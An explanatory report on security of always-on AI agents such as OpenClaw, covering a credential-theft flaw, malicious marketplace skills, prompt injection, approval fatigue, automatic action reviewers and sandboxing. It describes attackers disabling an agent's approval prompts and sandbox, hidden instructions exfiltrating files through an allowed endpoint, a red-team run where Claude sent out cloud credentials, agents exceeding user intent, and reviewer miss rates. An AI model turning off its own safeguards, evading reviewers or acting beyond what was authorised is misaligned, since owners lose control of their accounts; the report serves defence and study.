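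The owner of an OpenClaw agent manages the gateway from a web page called the Control UI. The browser stores a credential for the gateway so that the owner does not have to enter a password each time. In early 2026, the page also accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address without checking it and sent the stored credential. If the photographer clicked a link that opened her control page but gave a thief's server as the gateway address, the thief received her credential.

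An owner can set the gateway to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but this did not stop outsiders from using a stolen credential, because the victim's browser runs on that computer too. When a web page opens this kind of connection, the browser attaches the name of the site the page came from, and a properly secured server refuses sites it doesn't recognise. OpenClaw's server did not check the name, so a hostile page could reach the gateway through the victim's browser. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who discovered the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that the whole attack took milliseconds once the victim had opened the page.

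The credential carried administrator rights, so an attacker could turn off the agent's approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and onto the computer itself, and then run any command. Levin pointed out that OpenClaw's developers had designed the prompts and the sandbox to contain a misbehaving model, for instance after a prompt injection. These safeguards did nothing against someone who could log in and switch them off, although users might expect them to limit this attack too.

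The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. OpenClaw released version 2026.1.29 on 30 January 2026. According to the security company SonicWall, the first fix made the control page ask for confirmation whenever the gateway's address changed. That stops the silent theft but relies on the owner to notice a bad address. Since version 2.0, the page has also discarded the old gateway's saved password before connecting to a different gateway.

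### Gateways on the open internet

The one-click attack needed a victim to open a web page, but some owners made even that step unnecessary by leaving the gateway open to anyone. They usually had a sensible reason to open the control page to outside connections, since an agent on a home computer is hard to reach from a phone and one on a rented cloud server has no screen of its own.

An owner could also expose the gateway without realising. Ying and colleagues note that by default it did not strictly authenticate connections from its own machine, presumably because whoever sits at the machine is the owner. But people who put a service on the web often place a forwarding program, called a reverse proxy, in front of it. If the proxy ran on the same machine and nobody had configured it to pass on visitors' real addresses, every visitor seemed to be local, and the gateway let strangers in as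 if they were the owner. A release at the end of March 2026 ended the default trust in local connections.

According to Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, a misconfigured control page could let an outsider read the agent's complete configuration file, including every credential in it, and months of private messages from all the connected chat services (Krebs on Security, 2026). The outsider could also write to the owner's contacts in her name, and hide or alter messages before she saw them, since she sees her conversations through the agent. This activity would look normal on the connected services because it would come from the agent she had already connected.

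Counts of exposed gateways vary widely. O'Reilly found hundreds in a cursory search. Censys, a company that continually scans internet addresses, counted 21,639 on 31 January. An unofficial blog post, CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026), put the number above 30,000 on 16 February. A later HackerNoob.tips article, written by an AI assistant running on OpenClaw, gave a figure above 40,000. Neither of the last two sources explains where its number came from.

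Some of the increase is probably real, as OpenClaw was gaining users very quickly in those weeks. But a scan of this kind typically requests the front page at each address and counts the ones that look like OpenClaw's. This shows that a stranger can reach the login but not whether they can get past it. CoClaw describes all of its 30,000 gateways as open to remote takeover, which a scan of front pages could not establish. The number that strangers could have controlled was probably much smaller, though the hundreds O'Reilly found show that it wasn't negligible.

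### Skills and the rights they inherit

Owners can also introduce a security problem themselves by installing a skill. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and owners can add others for the whole machine or for a single workspace. The main public source is ClawHub, a marketplace where developers upload skills for anyone to download.

Skills do not have their own permissions, unlike phone apps, which need the owner's approval to use the camera. The model receives a skill's instructions together with the owner's, and the agent runs the skill's scripts with whatever access the agent has. If the photographer installs a skill that tidies up invoices, the skill can in principle read all her mail and use her payment credentials. Plugins, which add code to OpenClaw itself, require at least as much trust.

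The harmful part of a skill can be a script or instructions written in plain English. In early February 2026, Koi Security, a company that checks software add-ons, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign. Their instructions included a step to install a supposed prerequisite, which was really a password-stealing program.

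The 12% is the share of skills in the catalogue that were malicious, not the share of skills people had installed. One group can greatly increase that share by uploading hundreds of skills, even if hardly anyone downloads them. Without that campaign, Koi would have counted six malicious skills out of about 2,500. That is reassuring about the typical developer on ClawHub, but it is still concerning that ClawHub let one group publish 335 malicious skills.

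Skills may also put users at risk through carelessness, without their developers meaning any harm. Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills that month and found 283, about 7%, that exposed credentials. Typically the instructions had the agent pass a key or password through the model as plain text, so it could end up in a log or a reply. Cisco's researchers tested a plainly hostile third-party skill that sent the user's data out and injected instructions into the agent without the user noticing.

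OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, check the skills on ClawHub. Antivirus scanners mainly recognise malicious code, so they are poorly suited to catching a skill whose only harmful part is its instructions. The OpenClaw blog describes two later additions that address this gap more directly. SkillSpector, a tool developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA, looks for hidden instructions, and a card for each skill shows what the skill does and where it came from. The Chinese company Tencent has since contributed another scanner. At the end of March, OpenClaw also began blocking plugin installations when its own scan finds dangerous code.

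Screening creates problems for honest developers. In one month in spring 2026, ClawHub's moderators closed more than 700 cases, and about 460 of these were appeals from developers whose skills the automatic scan had wrongly flagged. A scan can also only check what a skill contains at the time, so a skill that downloads further instructions when it runs can change its behaviour after it has passed.

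OpenClaw itself has also been installed without users' consent. In January, an attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a bug report for Cline, a programming assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort such reports. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reports that thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the system.

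### What users and developers reported

Individual attacks and scans reveal little about which problems come up most in everyday use. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined public reports of problems. They collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026 and used two language models to pick out those about security. Human reviewers read the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept the 162 that described a concrete concern. The researchers also took 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180. The developers had already closed 137 of these.

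Two people then classified each report separately using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. Some reports contained more than one weakness, so the 342 reports yielded 521 instances, which the researchers grouped into eight categories.

| Category | Instances | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Exposed gateways, weak logins, agents acting beyond their permissions |
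| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files leaking through replies, logs or control pages |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text influencing the model or its tools |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Skills, plugins or other dependencies running unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services reachable from outside, or requests sent to unsafe addresses |
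| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Repeated tool calls or retries that run up costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Akhond and colleagues conclude that most of these are failures of trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs. A trust boundary is a point where a program should check what it receives instead of trusting the previous step. An agent has several in a row: text from a web page enters the model's input, the model's output becomes a command, and the command runs with the owner's credentials. If the checks are weak, a fault at the first boundary carries through to the last.

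The researchers think standard methods can deal with poorly stored passwords, exposed network services and missing logs. They consider problems with access, injection and execution harder to deal with, because an agent uses its permissions by choosing tools, and outside text can influence that choice. One Reddit user complained that an agent connected to Discord and Telegram had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The access controls may have been at fault, or the model may have misjudged what its owner wanted, and with an agent it can be hard to tell which.

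The percentages reflect what people report more than what goes wrong. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the weaknesses were exploitable. Reddit posts supplied 329 of the 521 instances, about two per post, so a user who listed several dangers was counted several times. One post they quote warns that more than 900 gateways were exposed, repeating news rather than describing something that happened to the poster.

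The study may also have missed many relevant posts. To check the filter, the reviewers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. But the models rejected roughly 24,000 posts. If 1% of those were relevant, the study missed about 240, more than it kept, and a random sample of 200 would include none of them about 13% of the time. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

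Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of security advice from the replies on Reddit. The most common was to restrict what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). This is good advice, but they see its frequency as a sign that users are making up for missing safeguards that OpenClaw should have had built in.

### Agents that can change their own settings

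*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on penetration tests, which are attacks carried out to find weaknesses before criminals do. A team from IBM Research tested two commercial agent products in 2025, neither of them OpenClaw. The team managed to run its own code on the servers behind both products, even though both had been through stricter development and review than open-source agents usually get. This gives some reason to doubt that these security problems are simply the result of a hobby project growing too fast.

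The first product was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs on GitHub. It could run only commands from an approved list, but two of the approved tools have little-known features that start other programs, so the list allowed far more than was intended. The testers then found that the assistant's server could reach stored copies of other projects' code. GitHub's formatting also lets an author hide text from human readers while the agent still receives it. The development team had assumed that anyone who asked the assistant to look at a bug report consented to everything it did as a result, but hidden text meant that users could not see what they were agreeing to.

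The second product let customers build their own chatbots, with tools written in Python. A debugging screen ran this code without involving the model, so the model's training to refuse dangerous requests made no difference. Files also persisted between sessions, so one customer might find what another had left behind. Two products are a small sample, but conventional security practice already covers their faults.

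Eykholt and colleagues then reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that it typically runs with the same rights as its owner, and that its main session ran outside any sandbox by default. Its program files and settings are on the same disk as the owner's files, so an agent that can edit those files can also edit its own settings, including the ones that control its safeguards. In theory, a prompt injection could get the agent to disable its protections one after another. On a computer that allows administrator commands without a password, the agent could even change the owner's login.

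An agent that can change its own settings could turn off its safeguards, with much the same result as in CVE-2026-25253, where the attacker disabled them before doing anything else. The attacker needed a software bug and a stolen credential, whereas the agent would only be using rights that its owner had given it. Eykholt and colleagues call the attacker's route a passing implementation bug and the agent's "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user". No patch removes this risk while the agent keeps those rights. The settings have to be stored where the agent cannot write to them, which in practice means using a sandbox or a separate user account.

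The review also criticises how complicated OpenClaw's permissions had become. Owners could set rules for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and further rules determined which took priority. An owner could easily weaken her protection by mistake, and an automatic audit might miss the mistake because the rule would be valid even though it wasn't what she meant.

### The maintainers' reply

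Steinberger thinks that much of the criticism mistakes OpenClaw's intended functions for flaws. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw blog, he writes that GitHub recorded 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 as genuine and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports submitted as critical. His examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things."

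Steinberger is particularly annoyed by *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and documented serious failures. He says they gave the agents administrator rights, turned off the guardrails and sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The paper later acknowledged that the guardrails were disabled. Steinberger writes that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. People who share an agent with someone they don't trust also share its tools, which he considers intended behavior, not a bug.

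The figures support his complaint that a raw count of reports is a bad measure of security, but 535 genuine flaws in 110 days is still almost five a day. The maintainers also judge reports against their own description of how OpenClaw should behave, so a report they close as invalid may describe dangerous behavior that they intended. The photographer follows the rule about one trusted person, since nobody else gives her agent orders. But the rule doesn't protect her from a stranger's email or a skill she installed from ClawHub, because neither involves sharing the agent with anyone.

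Many of the published flaws were ordinary bugs, which a patch can fix without removing anything the owner wanted. In one from GitLab's list, OpenClaw's extension for the chat service Feishu would fetch web addresses supplied by an attacker without checking where they led. In another, OpenClaw could let people the owner had approved only for private messages use it in group chats too. The unchecked address behind CVE-2026-25253 was also an ordinary bug.

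Owners are partly responsible for exposed gateways, but safer defaults can prevent most of them. The rights that skills inherit and the agent's ability to change its own settings are design problems, because any real fix removes something the agent could do before. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), made a similar distinction, saying that OpenClaw's developers can work on vulnerabilities but can't easily solve the problem of an agent that acts on its own, which is also why people want it.

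### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

The August release, OpenClaw 2.0, mainly improves the defaults and fixes bugs. The installer now stops before completing a setup that would put the agent on a network without authentication (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). According to TechSpot, the new version also shows owners where a plugin comes from before they install it. According to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, it rechecks details such as a plugin's publisher and version, and stops or asks again if they no longer match. In supported cases, it can also send a password to an approved website without showing the password to the model, which addresses the kind of leak that Snyk found.

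According to the notes, some weaknesses remain. OpenClaw does not encrypt the passwords and keys in its new secret store, so anyone who can read the store's folder can read them. A file path could also change in the brief gap between OpenClaw checking it and using it. The new version lets several people work with one agent, but Pogorelec says its developers don't consider the sharing controls a security boundary.

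Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, says the update also contains roughly half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted, from 933 people, 569 of them new to it. The spring studies therefore describe a substantially different program. Some of the flaws they found are gone, but so much new code has almost certainly introduced others. Trail of Bits has since completed a broad audit of the project through an OpenAI initiative.

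The default that worried Eykholt and colleagues has not changed. Version 2.0 offers stricter modes for each session, from read-only to full access, but sessions created before the upgrade keep their old settings unless the owner changes them. Commands still run directly on the computer unless the owner turns on the sandbox, so an agent with the default settings can probably still edit the files meant to restrain it.

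## Permissions and approvals before the agent acts

Permissions are the settings that most need protection from the agent. The harness checks them before running a tool call, and usually either runs the call automatically, waits for the owner's consent, or blocks it. The photographer might let her agent save invoices freely, require it to ask before it pays a company for the first time, and forbid it to change any password.

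### How the harness sorts an action

Ordinary code handles most permission checks. When the model returns a tool call, the harness compares the tool's name and the call's details with a list of rules. A rule can cover a whole tool, such as sending email, or only some uses, such as payments above $50 or changes to files outside one folder. If no rule matches, the harness applies a default.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the mode a user selects in Claude Code determines which actions need approval by default. In Manual mode, Claude can read files in the project folder but has to ask before most edits, commands and network access. Other modes let it edit files or do nearly anything without asking. Users can also add their own rules. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule brings up a prompt even in the mode that skips almost all other checks. Users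 who tire of prompts can therefore turn most of them off and keep the ones they specifically asked for.

Code can easily check that a payment is under $50, because the amount is in the tool call. Checking that the photographer has paid the company before is harder, because the harness would need a reliable list of past payments. The agent's memory isn't reliable enough, since a stranger's email may have added to it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests designs for approval prompts, similarly warns against skipping a prompt because the agent claims that the owner asked for the action. It also shows why a limit on each payment needs a limit on the total. In its simulations, a payment split into small pieces always went through unless there was a total limit, which blocked it every time. The photographer could let the agent spend up to $50 per bill and $150 a week, for example.

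The harness also can't determine from permissions whether an action is part of the job. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, participants described agents that did more than asked without breaking any permission. For example, an agent allowed to save files in the accounts folder could rearrange the whole folder when its owner only wanted one invoice filed.

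### What the products ask about

When Google announced Gemini Spark in May, it said that owners would have to turn the agent on and that Spark would check with them before "major actions" (Gizmodo, 2026). This leaves open what counts as major. Google is more specific about Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that predates Spark. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the agent should ask before it sends a message, changes the owner's data, buys something, submits a web form or schedules an event. For passwords and payment details, it may pause and have the owner take over the browser. Spark's rules may well be similar, since it does much the same work.

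Gemini Agent also draws up a plan, and the owner can confirm or decline each task in it. The owner can also accept every task at once with a "Confirm all" button, which is convenient but makes it easy to approve the plan without reading it.

OpenAI's rules for Dots depend partly on who started the work. When nobody has given a Dot a task, it looks for ways to help but has read-only access to the owner's apps. Riley explains that this means it cannot send messages or change anything in them. Once it has a task, it can act, but an automatic reviewer must first approve anything that could affect the owner's accounts or share information. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent over a safety concern.

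The owner can adjust this through Custom Rules, which require approval for particular actions or block them. Some jobs, such as changing a password, always remain with the owner. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports these details and describes a demonstration in which a Dot notices that its owner is working through dinner. It suggests two meals with prices, and after the owner picks one, it waits for approval before placing the order.

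The read-only limit is a good idea because an agent is most likely to surprise its owner when it acts on its own initiative. But the limit presumably wouldn't apply to the photographer's bill-paying rule, which is a standing task. A read-only agent also reads emails from strangers, and their contents may influence a later task in which it has more access.

Perplexity's Personal Computer and Meta's Muse also offer approvals. Perplexity's Portable Computer asks for permission before it sends data to the cloud, which protects the owner's privacy but does not stop a bad payment.

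### Why approvals weaken with use

An approval prompt takes a few seconds to read, but prompts become a problem when there are dozens a day and nearly all of them are harmless. The best data come from Claude Code, whose users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

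A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 97% of the requests were fine, a perfectly attentive user would also have accepted 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean closer reading.

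In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

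The testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had little to lose, so an owner whose own money is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%. The low stakes do less to explain the decline over a session, because they were the same for everyone and the main difference was how many prompts a tester had already seen. The decline also fits older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a security warning each time it reappears.

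Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviews when they were tired or short of time. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarises a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Careful people may focus on checking the finished product, which wouldn't show an email the agent sent along the way.

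Many users eventually turn off the prompts. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had also written rules allowing certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

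Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The strategy also requires someone to watch the agent, as a programmer at a desk often does, but the owner of an always-on agent usually doesn't.

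*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and some did so to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

An inbox agent would need fewer approval prompts than a programming agent, but perhaps still too many. In tests on AgentDojo's harmless tasks, the designs in *Approve What, Exactly?* required approval an average of 0.75 times per task. At that rate, 20 tasks a day would mean 15 prompts a day for the photographer, or more than 5,000 a year.

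When an agent asks for approval less often, it matters which prompts remain. The same study simulated an owner who becomes more likely to approve with every prompt. When the harness asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded 31% of the time, and 25 of those percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. These figures depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, so they are not a guide to real owners. The simulation does show that when prompts are cut, actions the owner might have approved inattentively can go ahead without any approval.

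### Prompts that owners can't judge

Even an attentive owner needs to know what she is agreeing to. Weak approval prompts contributed to 31 of the file problems reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, because they showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands, and approving the request approves all of them.

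*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts in existing products. ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus asked whether to allow an action without giving any context, so users mostly had to guess. Claude Code shows every proposed change to a file, and the programming agent Devin can present a whole plan. But most prompts are requests to run a single command, and these give the user the least information.

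Suppose the photographer's agent asks, "Pay the print lab's invoice?" She would probably say yes, but she might not if the prompt showed that the account number was different from last time and had come from an email that morning. The harness should take these details from the tool call and her payment records rather than let the model write the prompt, because a model already misled by the email is likely to write a description that misleads her too.

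*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. This would help her decide which prompts need the most attention. She can move a misfiled invoice back in a few seconds, but she may never recover a payment to a thief.

### When the owner is asleep

An always-on agent will sometimes need approval while its owner is asleep. OpenClaw can wait until she wakes, which is fine for most invoices. But she then has a list of requests from several tasks, hasn't seen what led to any of them, and probably wants to get through the list quickly.

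The harness can also refuse to run an action. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that runs only what the user approved in advance and denies anything else that would bring up a prompt. The photographer's $50 rule is this kind of advance approval. It lets the agent work at night, but she is approving invoices she hasn't seen and that may not exist yet.

Google advises owners of Gemini Agent not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because they may be offline and unable to stop a mistake. This advice is sound, but it excludes much of what people want an always-on agent for. OpenAI found that waiting for approval often made long background sessions impossible in Codex, its programming agent.

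### Automatic reviewers

Unlike a person, an automatic reviewer can check actions at any hour without getting bored. Anthropic has published the most detail about how one works. Claude Code's auto mode skips review for actions that only read or search and for anything the user's narrower rules allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, since the programmer can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands, web requests and actions in outside services.

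The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and leaves out the pages and files to keep any instructions planted in them away from the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

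More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending private information outside and using credentials the agent happened to find. Another rule stops the agent from changing its own permissions, which the IBM researchers found OpenClaw could do. The reviewer must also judge whether the user authorised the specific action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to get a role with full administrative control.

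After a refusal, the run continues. The harness tells the agent why the reviewer refused and instructs it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is available. This limit is important because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. The other route is sometimes safer but sometimes leads to the same bad result.

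Automatic review started with programmers and is quickly becoming the normal form of consent for other users. Anthropic made auto mode the default on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026 and began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, and a check of the same name now covers Dots. OpenAI also uses Auto-review internally to run persistent agents like OpenClaw.

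### Ten thousand actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of auto-review with a count from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under the older settings. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

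The user therefore got three permission prompts instead of 720. If each prompt takes ten seconds, that is half a minute instead of two hours. Three prompts are also few enough to read properly. Trębacz and colleagues argue that fewer interruptions make people safer as well as faster, because frustrated users otherwise switch to Full Access, a mode that removes all restrictions.

The count doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Suppose that all seven refusals were correct and that the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful actions it sees. Then 7/c harmful actions reached it, and the number it approved is

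7/c − 7.

If all seven of the reviewer's refusals were correct and it catches 89% of harmful actions, it let through about one. If it catches half, it let through seven, and if it catches a tenth, it let through 63. OpenAI would have published the same figures in each case, and also if no harmful action had reached the reviewer and all seven refusals were false alarms.

To find out, someone would have to examine the 713 approved actions, and a quick check might not be enough. If seven were harmful, a random sample of 100 would miss all seven about a third of the time.

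An inbox agent would also need review for a much larger share of its actions. A programming agent works mostly on files in one folder, which is why 93% of the actions in OpenAI's example never left the sandbox. The photographer's agent sends email and pays bills, and these actions affect outside accounts. With more actions under review, the reviewer's error rate would matter more.

### How often reviewers are wrong

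Most published error rates come from Anthropic, including results from two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs.

| Who reviewed | Test | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (March 2026) | 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode (March 2026) | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode (August 2026) | The dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
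| The 1,053 human testers | The same commands | 86% |
| Auto mode (August 2026) | Apollo Research's artificial attacks | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Auto-review in Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Trajectory Labs' prompt injections | 5.8%, compared with 19% in Full Access |

The 17% is probably the most informative figure because it comes from real cases, but it represents only about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who tells Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the photographer may not want her agent to pay a disputed amount when she tells it to sort out the print lab's bill. Anthropic tried rewording the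 reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The error rate also depends partly on design choices. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That trade-off may suit a programmer with backups, but if an agent had access to a bank account, many owners would probably accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

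None of the 720 attempts against Claude succeeded in Trajectory Labs' test, but this result shows little about the reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex result is more useful because Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%. However, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

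Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June, using only those that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable outside test, a benchmark of ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed a large share of risky actions. File edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the reviewer, and these counted as misses in the benchmark. This seems a little harsh for a programming tool, since programmers can usually reverse an edit, but it would be fair for an agent that manages the only copy of someone's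 accounts.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The photographer could similarly leave routine actions to the reviewer and add an ask rule for any new payee or changed account number. She would then get perhaps a few prompts a month and have a good reason to read each one.

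## Sandboxes, separate accounts and limited credentials

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers both let some harmful actions through, so it matters how much damage one such action can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, calls this the blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. The company's engineers have put most of their effort into containment, which limits what an agent can do. The operating system, the network or an outside service enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement.

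In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to detect actions the user didn't ask for, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on Claude's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

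*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes agents of this kind as insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the system in one loop. The photographer needs the untrusted input, which is her mail, and she wanted an agent for its autonomy. It is easier to cut the agent's access. The usual principle, least privilege, is to give a program only the access its job requires. Her agent needs to read new mail, save files in one folder, add rows to one spreadsheet and pay small bills. It doesn't need her picture archive, her tax returns or the ability to install programs.

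### Files

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on the user's desktop computer and works in a folder the user selects. Anthropic offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The photographer could let Cowork read and write in her accounts folder without deleting anything, and give it no access to her other files. A hijacked agent then couldn't delete her picture archive or open her tax return. It could presumably still overwrite the accounts spreadsheet with wrong figures, so she would need a backup.

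File limits are easy to get slightly wrong. A folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the disk, and if the harness checks the link's location instead of its target's, the agent can use the link to reach a file outside the folder. The limits also have to apply early enough. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by waiting for the user's agreement before loading the project's settings.

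Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. According to Nvidia's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write to only two folders, and the rest are read-only. These limits would prevent the agent from editing settings stored elsewhere, which the IBM researchers worried an agent could do. This is Nvidia's own description of what the sandbox should do, and it includes no results from attacks on the sandbox.

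### Network access

Read-only access protects a file from changes but not from theft. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent with no file limits can easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The usual network limit is an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. NemoClaw blocks any address that isn't on its list and asks the operator whether to allow it. OpenAI (2026) describes similar rules for its employees' use of Codex. They allow expected addresses, block some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's web searches use copies of pages OpenAI has already stored, so they don't contact live sites. Administrators can set such rules so that employees can't override them.

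Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. It lets the agent read files freely but change only those in the project folder. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can do most of its work inside it without asking. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, although people may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

An allowlist would have stopped the thief from receiving the photographer's tax return through a web address, because his server wouldn't be on the list, but it wouldn't have stopped the email version of the theft, because the agent has to reach her mail service.

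Cowork had a gap of this kind. It has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its allowlist. An outside report showed that an attacker could place a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account. The network check allowed the upload because it examined only the address, which was permitted.

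Anthropic now treats allowlisting a service as permission to use everything that service can do. It added a check inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's own session token, so an upload with someone else's key fails. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex allow every address ending in openai.com and may need a similar check.

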